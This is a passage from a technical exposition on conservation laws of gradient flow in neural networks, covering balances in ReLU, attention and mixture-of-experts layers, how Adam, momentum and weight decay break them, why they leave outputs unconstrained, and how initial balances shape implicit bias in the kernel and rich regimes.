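A mixture-of-experts layer contains several such blocks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output. The gate computes a score for each expert by multiplying the input by that expert's gate vector, then converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every gate vector does not change the output, and the sum of the gate vectors stays fixed during training. The sum of the weight vectors in a classifier's final softmax layer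 stays fixed for the same reason. Tran and colleagues show that the list of fixed quantities is the same when the gate uses only the highest-scoring experts, provided that it uses at least two.

They also state the law for gates that apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to each score and then divide by the total, but there it fails the orthogonality criterion. Suppose two experts have scores 0 and 2. The sigmoid gate gives the first expert a share of 0.36, and raising both scores by 1 changes that share to 0.43. A softmax gate gives it 0.12 in both cases. The loss with a sigmoid gate can therefore have a slope in the direction that shifts all the gate vectors together, so training can change their sum.

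All of these lists describe individual blocks. The proof method of Tran and colleagues does not extend directly to normalization layers or stacks of layers, so nobody has a complete list for an entire standard transformer.

### How real training breaks the laws

Exact conservation needs infinitely small steps. In the two-weight model, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the balance to

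(a − ηgb)² − (b − ηga)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, and an error proportional to η² remains. In the earlier run from (1, 2) with η = 0.1, the balance moves from −3 to −2.88 in the first step and ends at about −2.85. With η = 0.01, it would end near −2.99.

*Transformative or Conservative?* gives a general bound. If h is a conserved quantity and η_i the size of step i, then after k steps

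E|h(θ_k) − h(θ_0)| ≤ (C_h C_L/2)(η_0² + η_1² + … + η_{k−1}²),

where E denotes the average over random choices of training data, C_h limits the curvature of h, and C_L limits the average squared size of the gradients. With constant steps, the bound grows as η²k. Over a fixed training time ηk, halving the step size therefore halves the bound. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/(k + 1), the error stays bounded however long training continues.

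The argument also holds when each step is computed from a random batch of examples, because a batch is itself a small dataset, so its gradient is also perpendicular to ∇h. The weak point is C_L, because there is no general guarantee that a deep network's gradients stay bounded.

Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, breaks the laws in a predictable way. If its strength is λ, the two-weight model follows da/dt = −gb − λa and db/dt = −ga − λb. The terms with g cancel as before, which leaves

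d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²).

The balance is therefore multiplied by e^(−2λt) after time t. With λ = 0.1, a balance of −3 becomes about −0.41 after 10 units of time. Marcotte and colleagues prove more generally that a conservation law of ordinary gradient flow still holds if one multiplies the weights by a factor that exactly offsets the decay, so any balance decays exponentially towards zero at a known rate.

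Momentum does more damage. It gives the weights inertia, so that past gradients continue to affect their movement. In continuous time, training then follows

d²θ/dt² + τ · dθ/dt = −∇L,

where τ acts as friction. Let P = a · da/dt − b · db/dt, which is half the rate at which the balance changes. Differentiating P gives

dP/dt = (da/dt)² − (db/dt)² − τP.

The loss terms cancel again, but the terms containing the weights' speeds remain. Starting from rest at (1, 2), as in the earlier example, a accelerates twice as fast as b, so the balance starts to rise.

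*Keep the Momentum* looked for replacement laws that might also depend on time and on the speed of the weights. It proved that two-layer ReLU networks without biases have none, and its computations on small examples found none for deeper ReLU networks or for networks with biases. Linear networks still have some laws, which resemble the conservation of angular momentum. In a linear network with a hidden layer of 10 neurons between two larger layers, the number of laws falls from 55 to 45. With very wide hidden layers, the number does not fall and can rise.

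Adam, a popular training method, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Transformative or Conservative?* examines a simplified version without averaging over past steps, in which every weight moves at the same speed and the sign of its derivative sets the direction. For the two-weight model, |a| − |b| then stays fixed instead of a² − b². Starting from (1, 2), both weights grow by the same amount until they reach about (1.56, 2.56), and a² − b² changes from −3 to about −4.12.

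The paper found no laws for larger linear networks or attention layers under this version of Adam, but the evidence is only numerical. For the linear networks, a program drew random weights, computed the signs of many possible gradients and checked how many independent directions they spanned. They spanned the entire weight space in every configuration beyond the scalar case. There is still no proof, and no similar analysis of the full algorithm.

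Some other methods preserve the laws. For example, natural gradient flow, which adjusts its direction using an estimate of the loss's curvature, preserves all the known balances of linear and ReLU networks, according to *Keep the Momentum*.

### Experiments that track the laws

Researchers have studied the gap between gradient flow and real training since at least 2021, when Kunin and colleagues published *Neural Mechanics: Symmetry and Broken Conservation Laws in Deep Learning Dynamics*. More recent experiments measure how quickly the conservation laws break down during training.

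In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 images. They used gradient descent on random batches, with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005 and no momentum or weight decay. They trained 10 models for 50 steps at each rate and tracked the difference between the squared sizes of two consecutive layers in the first block. They then trained a transformer to classify film reviews, with 8 models per learning rate, also for 50 steps, and tracked the query-key matrix of one attention head. In both experiments the conservation error grew in proportion to the square of the learning rate, as the bound predicts. Fifty steps are too few to show what happens over a full training run.

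Tran and colleagues ran longer tests, with 10 random starts for each configuration and no weight decay. Their language models used a much smaller version of the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with four experts per mixture-of-experts layer.

| Data | Model | Length of training | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | vision transformer, 6 layers, width 256 | 300 passes, all data in each step | 0.0001 to 0.0007 |
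| ImageNet-1K (images) | vision transformer, 12 layers, width 192 | 5 passes, 1,024 images per step | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Penn Treebank (text) | Qwen-3 architecture, 12 layers, width 192 | 300 passes, all data in each step | 0.000005 to 0.00005 |
| WikiText-103 (text) | Qwen-3 architecture, 12 layers, width 192 | 15,000 steps, 48 sequences per step | 0.000002 to 0.00001 |

For every block, the researchers measured how far the conserved quantities had moved relative to their starting values. The errors again followed the predicted η²k pattern for attention with and without rotary encoding, for SwiGLU blocks and for softmax gates. Because a quantity can also stay nearly constant when the weights have hardly moved, the researchers also tracked similar quantities that are not conserved, such as the sum W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K instead of the difference. These moved considerably more.

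The learning rates in the table make that a concern for the text experiments. On WikiText-103, the highest rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a total gradient-flow time of only 0.15, and η²k is 0.0000015. Unless the gradients are very large, the laws could hardly fail in these runs.

Slow drift alone does not prove a conservation law. For sigmoid gates, the sum of the gate vectors is not exactly conserved, yet Tran and colleagues report the same pattern of error growth, using much higher learning rates (0.01 to 0.05). While the scores are close to zero, all the sigmoid values are close to ½, and raising every score equally barely changes the shares. If the scores stayed in that range, the sum would drift slowly even without a conservation law.

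None of these experiments used Adam or weight decay, which are standard in training large language models. The results support the theory for small steps of plain gradient descent, but they do not show that the balances of a large language model keep their initial values through training.

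## Why the conserved quantities place no limit on outputs

Even if real training kept every balance exactly at its initial value, the balances would not reveal what a trained model will do. A model can learn only if training can change its outputs, so a quantity that stays fixed on every dataset must depend on something other than the outputs. A short proof follows from the orthogonality criterion, which requires the gradient of a conserved quantity to be perpendicular to every possible loss gradient.

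### The proof in three steps

Take any smooth function h of the weights that gradient flow keeps fixed on every dataset. Write f_i(x; θ) for output number i on input x, and use half the squared error as the penalty. For a dataset with a single example, the loss gradient is

Σ_i (f_i(x; θ) − y_i) ∇f_i(x; θ).

The desired outputs y_i can have any values. Suppose they all equal the current outputs except one, which lies 1 below its current value. Every term but one then disappears, and the loss gradient is simply the gradient of that output. So h must satisfy

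∇h(θ)·∇f_i(x; θ) = 0 for every output i, every input x and every setting θ.

Tran and colleagues use the criterion in this form. It covers inputs nobody has tried, because any input could appear in some dataset.

Next, take any differentiable quantity Q that depends on the outputs alone, such as a model's average score on a thousand test questions. By the chain rule, its gradient is a weighted sum of output gradients:

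∇Q = Σ_ij w_ij ∇f_i(x_j; θ),

where w_ij is the rate at which Q changes with output i on input x_j. A smooth average over infinitely many inputs has a gradient of the same kind. The network has finitely many weights, so a finite set of output gradients already spans all the directions that the others can take.

Finally, suppose that Q is also conserved on every dataset. Then ∇Q is perpendicular to every output gradient, and so to every weighted sum of them. ∇Q is itself such a sum, so it is perpendicular to itself. Only the zero vector has this property, so ∇Q is zero everywhere, and Q has the same value at any two settings connected by a continuous path.

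In the model f(x) = abx, for example, the outputs determine the slope ab and any function of it. The only smooth functions of ab that gradient flow conserves on every dataset are constants, such as f(0), which is always 0.

### Every balance fits every function

The proof rules out conserved quantities that the outputs determine. But even if the outputs do not determine a conserved quantity h, some values of h could still be incompatible with some functions. For h to be silent, every value of h must be compatible with every function.

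If the weights move in the direction of ∇h, each output changes at the rate ∇h·∇f_i = 0, while h rises at the rate ‖∇h‖². The function therefore stays the same while the conserved quantity changes. This holds for any smooth conservation law wherever its gradient is not zero, including any undiscovered laws of whole transformers. Gaps in the existing lists of laws therefore matter less. For instance, Nguyen and Montúfar argue that Tran and colleagues left a step unjustified in their proof for several attention heads, and they give their own proof, which also covers grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key and one value matrix.

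For the balance of abx, ∇h is (2a, −2b). Moving in this direction multiplies a by a growing factor and divides b by the same factor, which is the familiar rescaling. For a ReLU neuron, rescaling reaches every possible balance. Let p be the size of the neuron's outgoing weights and q the size of its incoming weights and bias, both nonzero. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by k and dividing the outgoing weights by k gives a balance of

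p²/k² − k²q².

As k increases from near zero, the balance falls continuously and takes every real value exactly once, while the neuron's contribution to the output stays the same. For example, a neuron with outgoing weight 3 and incoming weight 1 computes 3 max(0, x) and has a balance of 8. With k = √3, both weights are about 1.73 and the balance is 0. With k = 3, the weights are swapped and the balance is −8.

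If p or q is zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Its balance can still take any value, because the neuron can have outgoing weights of any size and incoming weights of zero, or the reverse.

The two-weight model shows the independence in both directions:

| Weights (a, b) | Function | Balance a² − b² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4x | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4x | 15 |
| (1, 4) | 4x | −15 |
| (1, 1) | x | 0 |
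| (3, 3) | 9x | 0 |

Someone who knows only that the balance is 0 cannot tell 4x from x or 9x. More generally, for any nonzero slope s and any balance c, the weights

a = √((c + √(c² + 4s²))/2) and b = s/a

have exactly that slope and that balance. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (2022) describes conserved quantities in this role, as coordinates that distinguish points along a minimum of the loss. Every point along such a minimum fits the data equally well.

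The table's last two rows also have a counterpart in real training. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with a constant step size and found that its attention laws could hold approximately while the training and validation losses fell. The falling losses mean that the function was changing even though the conserved quantities barely moved. However, conservation deteriorated over long runs in some blocks of weights.

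### Deep networks and attention heads

In a deep ReLU network, rescaling one neuron also shifts the balances of its neighbours, because its outgoing weights are incoming weights for the next layer. One can still set all the balances at once to any chosen values c_i. Multiply the incoming weights and bias of each neuron i by e^(r_i), divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, and let S be the sum of all squared weights and biases afterwards. The slope of S with respect to r_i is −2 times the balance of neuron i. Every balance therefore has its chosen value at a minimum of

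S + 2 Σ c_i r_i.

Such a minimum exists if every neuron lies on a path of nonzero weights from an input to an output. The scale factors along a path multiply to 1, so they cannot all be less than 1. Any large change in the r_i therefore makes at least one weight grow exponentially, and S outgrows the other term, which changes only linearly with the r_i.

An attention head without rotary encoding conserves a whole matrix, W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K, but this matrix is equally free. Suppose the product W_Q W_Kᵀ has full rank d_h. It then consists of d_h independent stretches with positive factors σ_i, its singular values. For each stretch, W_Q can supply any positive factor p_i as long as W_K supplies σ_i/p_i. With this choice the conserved matrix is diagonal, and its entries are

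p_i² − σ_i²/p_i².

Each entry of the diagonal matrix can take any real value. Rotating W_Q and W_K together can then turn this matrix into any symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues. The conserved quantity can therefore equal any symmetric matrix, whatever function the head computes. The same construction works for the value-output matrix and for two-layer linear networks.

### An exception for neurons with one outgoing weight

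A conserved quantity can also indicate which branch of a constant-balance curve the weights are on, and in a small ReLU network that branch can restrict the outputs.

Suppose a single neuron, f(x) = a max(0, bx), starts training at a = 2 and b = 1. Its balance, a² − b², stays at 3, so a can never fall below √3, or about 1.73, and no output can become negative. If the only example is x = 1 with desired output −1, gradient flow can't fit it. A quantity that records the balance together with the sign of a stays fixed on every dataset. This quantity is not silent, because for positive balances it excludes every function that has an output of the opposite sign to a.

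This does not contradict the three-step proof, because the outputs do not determine the recorded quantity. The weights (1, 2) compute the same function, 2 max(0, x), but have a balance of −3. Starting from these weights, a can pass through zero, and gradient flow can fit the negative output.

The restriction weakens quickly in larger networks. When a network has many neurons of each sign, the fixed signs exclude only functions that need more neurons of one sign than it has. When a neuron feeds two or more others, its outgoing weights form a vector that can reverse direction without passing through zero. Neurons in a language model typically have thousands of outgoing weights. The restriction could still matter for the last hidden layer of a network with a single output, such as one that rates answers.

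### Which conditions matter

The proof assumes gradient flow, but its conclusion also holds for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each derivative. If Q depends on the outputs and ∇Q is not zero, one can construct a dataset whose loss gradient is ∇Q by choosing the desired outputs, which set the weights w_ij in the sum. On this dataset, gradient flow changes Q at the rate −‖∇Q‖², and simplified Adam changes it at a rate equal to minus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇Q. Both rates are nonzero, so neither method conserves Q. For the two-weight model, Adam conserves |a| − |b| instead of the balance, but this quantity is also behaviourally silent.

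A smooth quantity cannot be both fixed on every dataset and readable from the outputs, but a yes-or-no property of a function sometimes can. In the one-weight model f(x) = a³x, the derivative of the output with respect to a is 3a²x. This vanishes at a = 0, so gradient flow that starts with a positive weight can approach zero but never cross it. The sign of the slope is therefore fixed on every dataset, and anyone can read it off the outputs. The proof does not apply to this sign because it jumps from −1 to 1 at a = 0 and has no gradient there.

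Marcotte and colleagues also require the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs to span the whole output space, so that the loss can push the outputs in every direction. Suppose a linear model has two outputs with separate weights, and the loss measures only the error of output 1. Training never changes the weights of output 2, so output 2 is conserved for every input, whatever the dataset.

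If training conserves a quantity on one dataset but not on all datasets, that quantity can also depend on the network's outputs, because one dataset may not produce gradients in every direction.

### A fixed sum of scores

The final layer of a classifier or language model seems at first to contradict the proof. It takes the dot product of a feature vector x with a weight vector θ_i for each class or token, and softmax converts the resulting logits, z_i = θ_i·x, into probabilities. If there are n classes and each weight vector has m entries, the layer has nm weights, and Marcotte and colleagues prove that it has exactly m independent conservation laws. The conserved quantities are the entries of the vector θ_1 + … + θ_n. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 features, there are 204,800,000 weights and 4,096 laws.

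Adding up the logits gives

z_1 + … + z_n = (θ_1 + … + θ_n)·x.

The vector on the right stays fixed during training. For given features, the sum of all the logits therefore stays exactly fixed too, even when the features come from an untested input and never arose in training.

It leaves every probability free. Suppose there are three classes and the logits must sum to 0. Logits of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88 give probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the same logits in reverse order give 10, 20 and 70 per cent. If the sum had to be 6 instead, adding 2 to every logit would meet the requirement and leave the probabilities unchanged. For any positive probabilities p_i that sum to 1, and any required total T, the logits

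z_i = ln p_i + (T − Σ_j ln p_j)/n

have that total and produce those probabilities. The column sums are also silent for the whole function at once. Adding one vector v to every θ_i changes the column sums by nv, which can be anything, and leaves the probabilities unchanged on every input.

When the logits are treated as the outputs, the usual loss, cross-entropy, fails the proof's condition on directions. The sum of the logits is therefore not a counterexample, even though it is conserved and depends on the outputs alone. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit i is p_i − y_i, where y_i is the desired probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so these derivatives sum to 0, and the loss can never push all the logits up together. A squared error on the logits could do so, and the column sums would then change. Nguyen and Montúfar state a related condition, that two predictions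 with the same loss for every possible label must be identical. Under cross-entropy, probabilities meet this condition but logits do not, since z and z + 1 always have the same loss.

The sum of the logits can matter if other software reads them directly. A filter that rejects an input when its highest logit is too low would be affected by a shift in the logits that leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In that system the logits are part of the behaviour, and the column sums do restrict them for given features, but only through one equation for 50,000 logits. In a full network, the earlier layers also change during training, so the same text can produce new features and a different sum.

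### Why energy is more informative

A ball thrown straight up at 10 metres per second rises about 5.1 metres if air resistance is negligible. We can calculate this height from the conservation of energy without following the ball, because energy depends on height and speed, which we want to predict, and stays constant during the flight. A balance has neither advantage, because it concerns the weights and their training, not the finished model's outputs.

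Noether's theorem does not carry over fully from mechanics to gradient flow because forces determine acceleration in mechanics, whereas the slope of the loss determines velocity in gradient flow. If no force acts on a mechanical system in a certain direction, its momentum in that direction keeps its initial value, and different values correspond to visibly different motions. In gradient flow, the weights never move in a direction without slope, so the counterpart of momentum is zero in every training run and cannot distinguish one run from another.

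What remains is a statement about velocity. If a symmetry moves the weights in the direction χ(θ), then gradient flow satisfies

χ(θ)·dθ/dt = 0.

If χ is the gradient of a function h, then the left-hand side is dh/dt, so h is conserved. For rescaling in the two-weight model, χ is (a, −b), which is the gradient of h = (a² − b²)/2. For many symmetries, χ is not the gradient of any function.

### Four symmetries and three laws

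In physics, symmetries and conservation laws can each be derived from the other under suitable conditions. In *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws*, Shi says this raises a philosophical puzzle about why symmetries should explain conservation laws and not the reverse. For gradient flow, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that every smooth conservation law produces a symmetry of the loss, at least for small changes, but that a symmetry need not produce a conservation law.

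Their example is the earlier linear network with eight weights and three conservation laws, written as f(x) = UVᵀx with 2 × 2 matrices U and V. Inserting an invertible matrix between the layers gives four independent continuous symmetries. Three stretch the hidden coordinates, along the first axis, the second axis, and the diagonal between them, and the fourth rotates them. The three stretches move the weights along the gradients of three conserved quantities, up to a constant factor, but the rotation does not give a fourth conserved quantity.

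A rotation's direction of movement cannot be the gradient of a function h, because the rotation eventually returns the weights to where they started. h would rise continuously along the way and end up higher than at the start, even though the weights were the same again. Nguyen and Montúfar use derivatives to test whether a direction field is a gradient. A field χ is locally a gradient exactly when ∂χ_i/∂θ_j = ∂χ_j/∂θ_i for all i and j. A rotation in the plane moves the point (u, v) in the direction (−v, u), for which these derivatives are −1 and 1, so the rotation fails the test.

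At typical settings, the eight weights of this network can therefore be described by four numbers that determine the function, three that training conserves, and one angle that belongs to neither group. The function and the conserved quantities together do not determine the weights.

### Gauge redundancy

Many symmetries of this kind in physics change a description without changing the thing described. Raising the voltage at every point of an isolated circuit by 100 volts changes no current, because currents depend only on voltage differences. In electromagnetism, the mathematical potentials can change by different amounts at different places and times while the electric and magnetic fields stay the same. Physicists call this freedom gauge redundancy. They often choose one convenient description, and the choice cannot affect a measurement. Rescaling all neurons until their balances are zero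 is a similar choice of description for a trained network.

Ferko, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory*, examine how far the comparison holds. They study an ensemble, meaning all the networks one can get by drawing weights at random from a given distribution. They describe it through averages over these draws, such as the average of f(x)f(y) for two inputs x and y. For any smooth change of the weights, these averages satisfy

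⟨δO⟩ = −⟨B·O⟩,

provided the distribution falls off fast enough at its edges. Here O is a quantity computed from the outputs, δO is its rate of change, and B measures how much the change disturbs the distribution of the weights.

Symmetries of the inputs or outputs make this identity informative. Rotating the input of an ordinary feedforward network has the same effect on the output as rotating the first layer's weights. If the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, so B = 0 and the average of f(x)f(y) must stay the same when x and y rotate together. Rotations of the outputs give the stronger result that all outputs share one correlation function and different outputs are uncorrelated. Shifting the input, by contrast, shifts the first layer's biases, which changes their distribution if they are Gaussian.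 Ferko and colleagues point out that in a network with cosine activations and uniformly distributed phases, the shift leaves the distribution unchanged.

For an attention head, Ferko and colleagues rotate W_Q and W_K together. This changes no output, so the left-hand side of the identity is zero. The right-hand side is also zero, even if the weight distribution favours some rotations over others and B is therefore not zero. Since O is the same at every point of the orbit, only the average of B around the orbit matters, and that average is zero because the orbit is closed. The identity becomes 0 = 0 and places no restriction on the outputs. Ferko and colleagues compare this with physics, where the charge associated with a gauge transformation has no effect on any observable quantity.

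The informative identities concern averages over random networks, so they need not hold for any one network. Suppose f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 with independent standard Gaussian weights. The average of f(1, 0)·f(0, 1) is 0, but a network with weights 2 and 3 gives 6. Training also changes the distribution of weights, and the new distribution may not have the same symmetry. A designer who wants every network to respect a rotation, a property called equivariance, has to build it into the architecture.

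### "Mostly boring"

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, reached a similar conclusion in an online post, where he called the conserved quantities "mostly boring". He described them as coordinates for the directions in which the loss is flat, useful for bookkeeping in a long calculation about training but not for understanding what a model does. He contrasted them with the energy and angular momentum of a ball of gas, which greatly affect how the gas behaves. Networks connected by a symmetry behave alike even if their conserved quantities differ.

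The replies mostly accepted that the conserved quantities of the standard symmetries place no limit on outputs, and looked for more interesting ones elsewhere. One commenter pointed to hidden symmetries, which can appear or vanish during training. For example, if several ReLU neurons in a layer are active on every input, they act as a linear layer, so one can insert an invertible matrix there too. Bushnaq had already considered such cases and doubted that their conserved quantities would be more interesting. The argument from ∇h supports that doubt wherever the symmetry preserves the outputs on all inputs, because moving along the symmetry then changes the conserved quantity without changing the function.

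Another commenter, who also found the standard symmetries boring, suggested studying the model before training. With the usual random initial weights, all rotations of a layer's activations are equally likely, which is a very large symmetry in a wide network. The proposal resembles the ensemble approach of Ferko and colleagues and has the same problem, that training breaks the symmetry. The commenter hoped that approximate symmetries might survive in partly trained networks, but did not know how to derive conserved quantities from them.

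Another reply argued that the gradient is more interesting than anything conserved because rescaling changes it. In the two-weight model the gradient is (gb, ga), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to ab. The weights (2, 2) and (400, 0.01) both compute 4x, but the gradient is (2g, 2g) at the first and (0.01g, 400g) at the second. Stanford AI Lab's *Neural Mechanics* also describes symmetries as affecting training, since they impose geometric constraints on the gradient and curvature of the loss, whatever the dataset. The commenter reported that rescaling networks to make the total gradient as small as possible sped up learning considerably and allowed networks of more than 100 layers to be trained without skip connections. The commenter added that normalization layers now seem to achieve much the same effect.

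## How initial weights and training data decide which function is learned

Rescaling a network leaves its function unchanged but alters the gradient, so two networks with identical outputs can learn different functions from the same data. This is the best reason not to dismiss the balances. Although they exclude no function, under gradient flow they help determine which function training reaches, and so what the trained model does outside its training set.

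### How the balance sets the speed of learning

In the model f(x) = abx, let w = ab be the slope and c = a² − b² the balance. The earlier equations da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga, where g is the rate at which the loss rises with w, give

dw/dt = b · da/dt + a · db/dt = −(a² + b²)g.

The sum a² + b² follows from w and c, because (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b². Hence

dw/dt = −√(c² + 4w²) · g.

Marcotte and colleagues derive the same equation. For the same g, the slope changes 20,000 times faster at (400, 0.01) than at (2, 2), although both settings compute the function 4x.

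When there is only one slope to learn, any dataset with a nonzero input has a single best slope, so the speed affects how long learning takes but not the result. The balance can change the result only when several functions fit the data equally well.

### One training example, many solutions

The smallest such case has two inputs:

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

Let w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. The only training example is x = (2, 1) with desired output 2, so every pair with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it exactly. Both products have the same positive balance c and start from a = √c and b = 0, so the initial function is zero for every c.

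With half the squared error as the loss, the speed equation becomes

dw_i/dt = √(c² + 4w_i²) · x_i · (2 − f(x)).

Let s be the error 2 − f(x) added up over training time, which serves as a measure of progress. The solution is then

w_i = (c/2) · sinh(2x_i s),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Training ends when 2w₁ + w₂ reaches 2.

| Balance c | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (0, 10) |
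|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.342 | 2 | 3.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.049 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.05 |

All four networks start from the same function and fit the example perfectly, but their outputs for (0, 10) differ by a factor of 80. When c is large, √(c² + 4w²) stays close to c, so the two products grow in proportion to their inputs, 2 to 1. When c is small, how fast a product grows soon depends mainly on its own size, so it grows exponentially. The first product's exponential growth rate is twice the second's, so it fits the example almost alone while the second is still negligible.

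If the balances can be unequal, a suitable choice can lead training to any fit with two positive weights, because when both balances are large, the final ratio of w₁ to w₂ is 2c₁ to c₂. For example, making c₂ a hundred times c₁ gives weights of about (0.04, 1.92) and an output of 19.2 for the input (0, 10).

The training data matter just as much. If the example is (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), again with desired output 2, the two products swap roles. With c = 0.01, the output for (0, 10) is then 9.75 instead of 0.49. The balances remain behaviourally silent, and predicting the learned function from them also requires knowing the initial function, the dataset and the training method.

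### Kernel and rich regimes

The top and bottom of the table correspond to the kernel regime and the rich limit in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020). In the kernel regime, the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights barely change during training, so the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Training then finds the fit closest to the initial function, with distance measured by those gradients. In the rich regime, the gradients change considerably, so the network can adapt its internal features to the data.

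In the worked example, a large balance leads to the fit with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.8, 0.4). A tiny balance leads towards the smallest |w₁| + |w₂|, which is (1, 0). For any balance in between, training minimizes

Q(w) = Σ_i ∫₀^{w_i} arcsinh(2z/c) dz

among all the fits. The solution above shows why. At the end of training arcsinh(2w_i/c) = 2x_i s, so the gradient of Q is a multiple of the training input x. That is exactly the condition for a minimum of Q along the line of fits. Q is an example of an implicit bias: nobody added it to the loss, but training minimizes it anyway.

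Woodworth and colleagues derived this formula for a slightly different model, f(x) = Σ(u_i² − v_i²)x_i, in which all weights start at the same value α. They describe the bias in terms of α, which determines the balance. Setting a = u + v and b = u − v gives ab = u² − v² and a² − b² = 4uv. Gradient flow keeps this balance, a² − b², at its initial value of 4α², so a balance of 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.05.

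The regimes differ greatly when only a few of many inputs matter. If r of d inputs are relevant, the rich limit needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize well, whereas the kernel regime needs on the order of d. But the rich limit is hard to reach in this model, because α may have to be exponentially small, and training from such small weights starts very slowly.

Extra depth makes it easier to reach. In the worked example, replacing the squares with cubes of the same initial size (α³ = 0.0025, matching the squares at α = 0.05) lowers the output for (0, 10) from 0.49 to 0.13. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to u and v with different starting values. Its solution for powers L above 2 implies that u^(2−L) + v^(2−L) stays fixed, so for cubes the conserved quantity is 1/u + 1/v.

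Nonlinear networks show a similar transition in experiments. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. Every network classified all the training images correctly, but the test error was about 1.4 per cent when the initial weights were at most twice their standard size and about 2.4 per cent when they were at least 50 times that size. Training only the output layer gave a test error of 2.7 per cent, so training the hidden layer had improved the networks with large initial weights only a little.

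They also fitted ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden neurons to a few points with one-dimensional inputs. Networks with small initial weights joined neighbouring points with straight segments, whatever the relative scale of the layers. Large initial weights produced smooth curves that resembled cubic splines, and the shape of the curves depended on that relative scale. All the networks gave the same outputs at the training points, but their outputs differed between those points.

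These results assume a loss that training can bring to zero at finite weights, such as squared error. In classification with an exponential loss, the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that sufficiently long training reaches the rich bias even from large initial weights, so the solution also depends on when training stops.

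### Which layer has the larger weights

The initial product ab can be tiny even when one of its factors is large. For a = 10 and b = 0.001, the product is 0.01, but a² + b² is about 100, which puts the network near the top of the table. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) call the relative size of the layers the "shape" of the initialization. They show that a sufficiently lopsided shape produces the kernel regime even when the initial function is very small. They simulated a problem with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which 5 mattered. Test error was low when the scale was small and the layers were balanced, and it rose as the shape became more lopsided.

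For a single product, which factor is larger doesn't matter, because the speed depends on c². For a neuron with several inputs, the sign of the balance matters too. An example is f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), again trained on (2, 1) with desired output 2, starting from a tiny function that weights both inputs equally. If a is very large and the incoming weights are tiny, a hardly moves, and training adjusts the incoming weights as in ordinary linear regression, ending close to 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. If the incoming weights are very large and a is tiny, only a changes appreciably, so the function keeps its initial direction and ends near 0.67x₁ + 0.67x₂. On the input (0, 10), the first function outputs about 4.0 and the second about 6.7.

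In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of start upstream, because the earlier layer learns faster, and the second kind downstream. They prove a formula for the solution that a single linear neuron reaches from any starting balance. The formula trades off the size of the solution against its agreement with the initial direction, and the initial direction dominates when the start is strongly downstream.

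Kunin and colleagues also found that an upstream start has a different effect in ReLU networks. In a linear neuron, moving only the incoming weights amounts to linear regression, so the network stays in the kernel regime. In a ReLU neuron, the direction of the incoming weights also determines which inputs activate the neuron. An upstream start can change this direction quickly, so the network learns new features while its weights move only a short distance. Among ReLU networks trained to imitate a smaller network with 100 inputs, those with small upstream starts had the lowest test loss. In other experiments, upstream starts made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and reduced the number of examples that networks needed to learn hierarchical data. They also shortened the delay in grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

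The balance can also change how much each neuron contributes to the same final function. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) started eight ReLU neurons with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, and trained them to imitate a single neuron. When all eight had the same balance, they all learned the target direction and each still contributed an eighth of the output. Wang then gave one neuron a balance of 32 and the others −32, so the first had an outgoing weight of about 5.66 and an incoming weight of length 0.022, and the others had the reverse. The first neuron turned towards the target and removed most of the error before the others could turn, and their contributions then shrank to zero.

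Wang proves this outcome for Gaussian inputs and sufficiently large imbalances, under both gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps. The time a single neuron needs to align with the target differs between balances D and −D by a factor that grows as D². In experiments with two competing features, changing only the balances also changed which neuron learned which feature. The networks would look very different to someone studying individual neurons, although in the eight-neuron case both compute the same function.

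### Why this gives no bound for large models

Predicting an output in the worked example requires the dataset and a formula that gives the solution from the starting weights. Such formulas exist only for simple networks. Azulay and colleagues recount that Vardi and Shamir proved in 2020 that no explicit function of the parameters describes the implicit bias even for one ReLU neuron trained with squared error. Azulay and colleagues obtained a partial result for a leaky ReLU neuron, which lets through a fraction of each negative signal. Woodworth and colleagues called an equally precise description of more complex models "too optimistic at this point".

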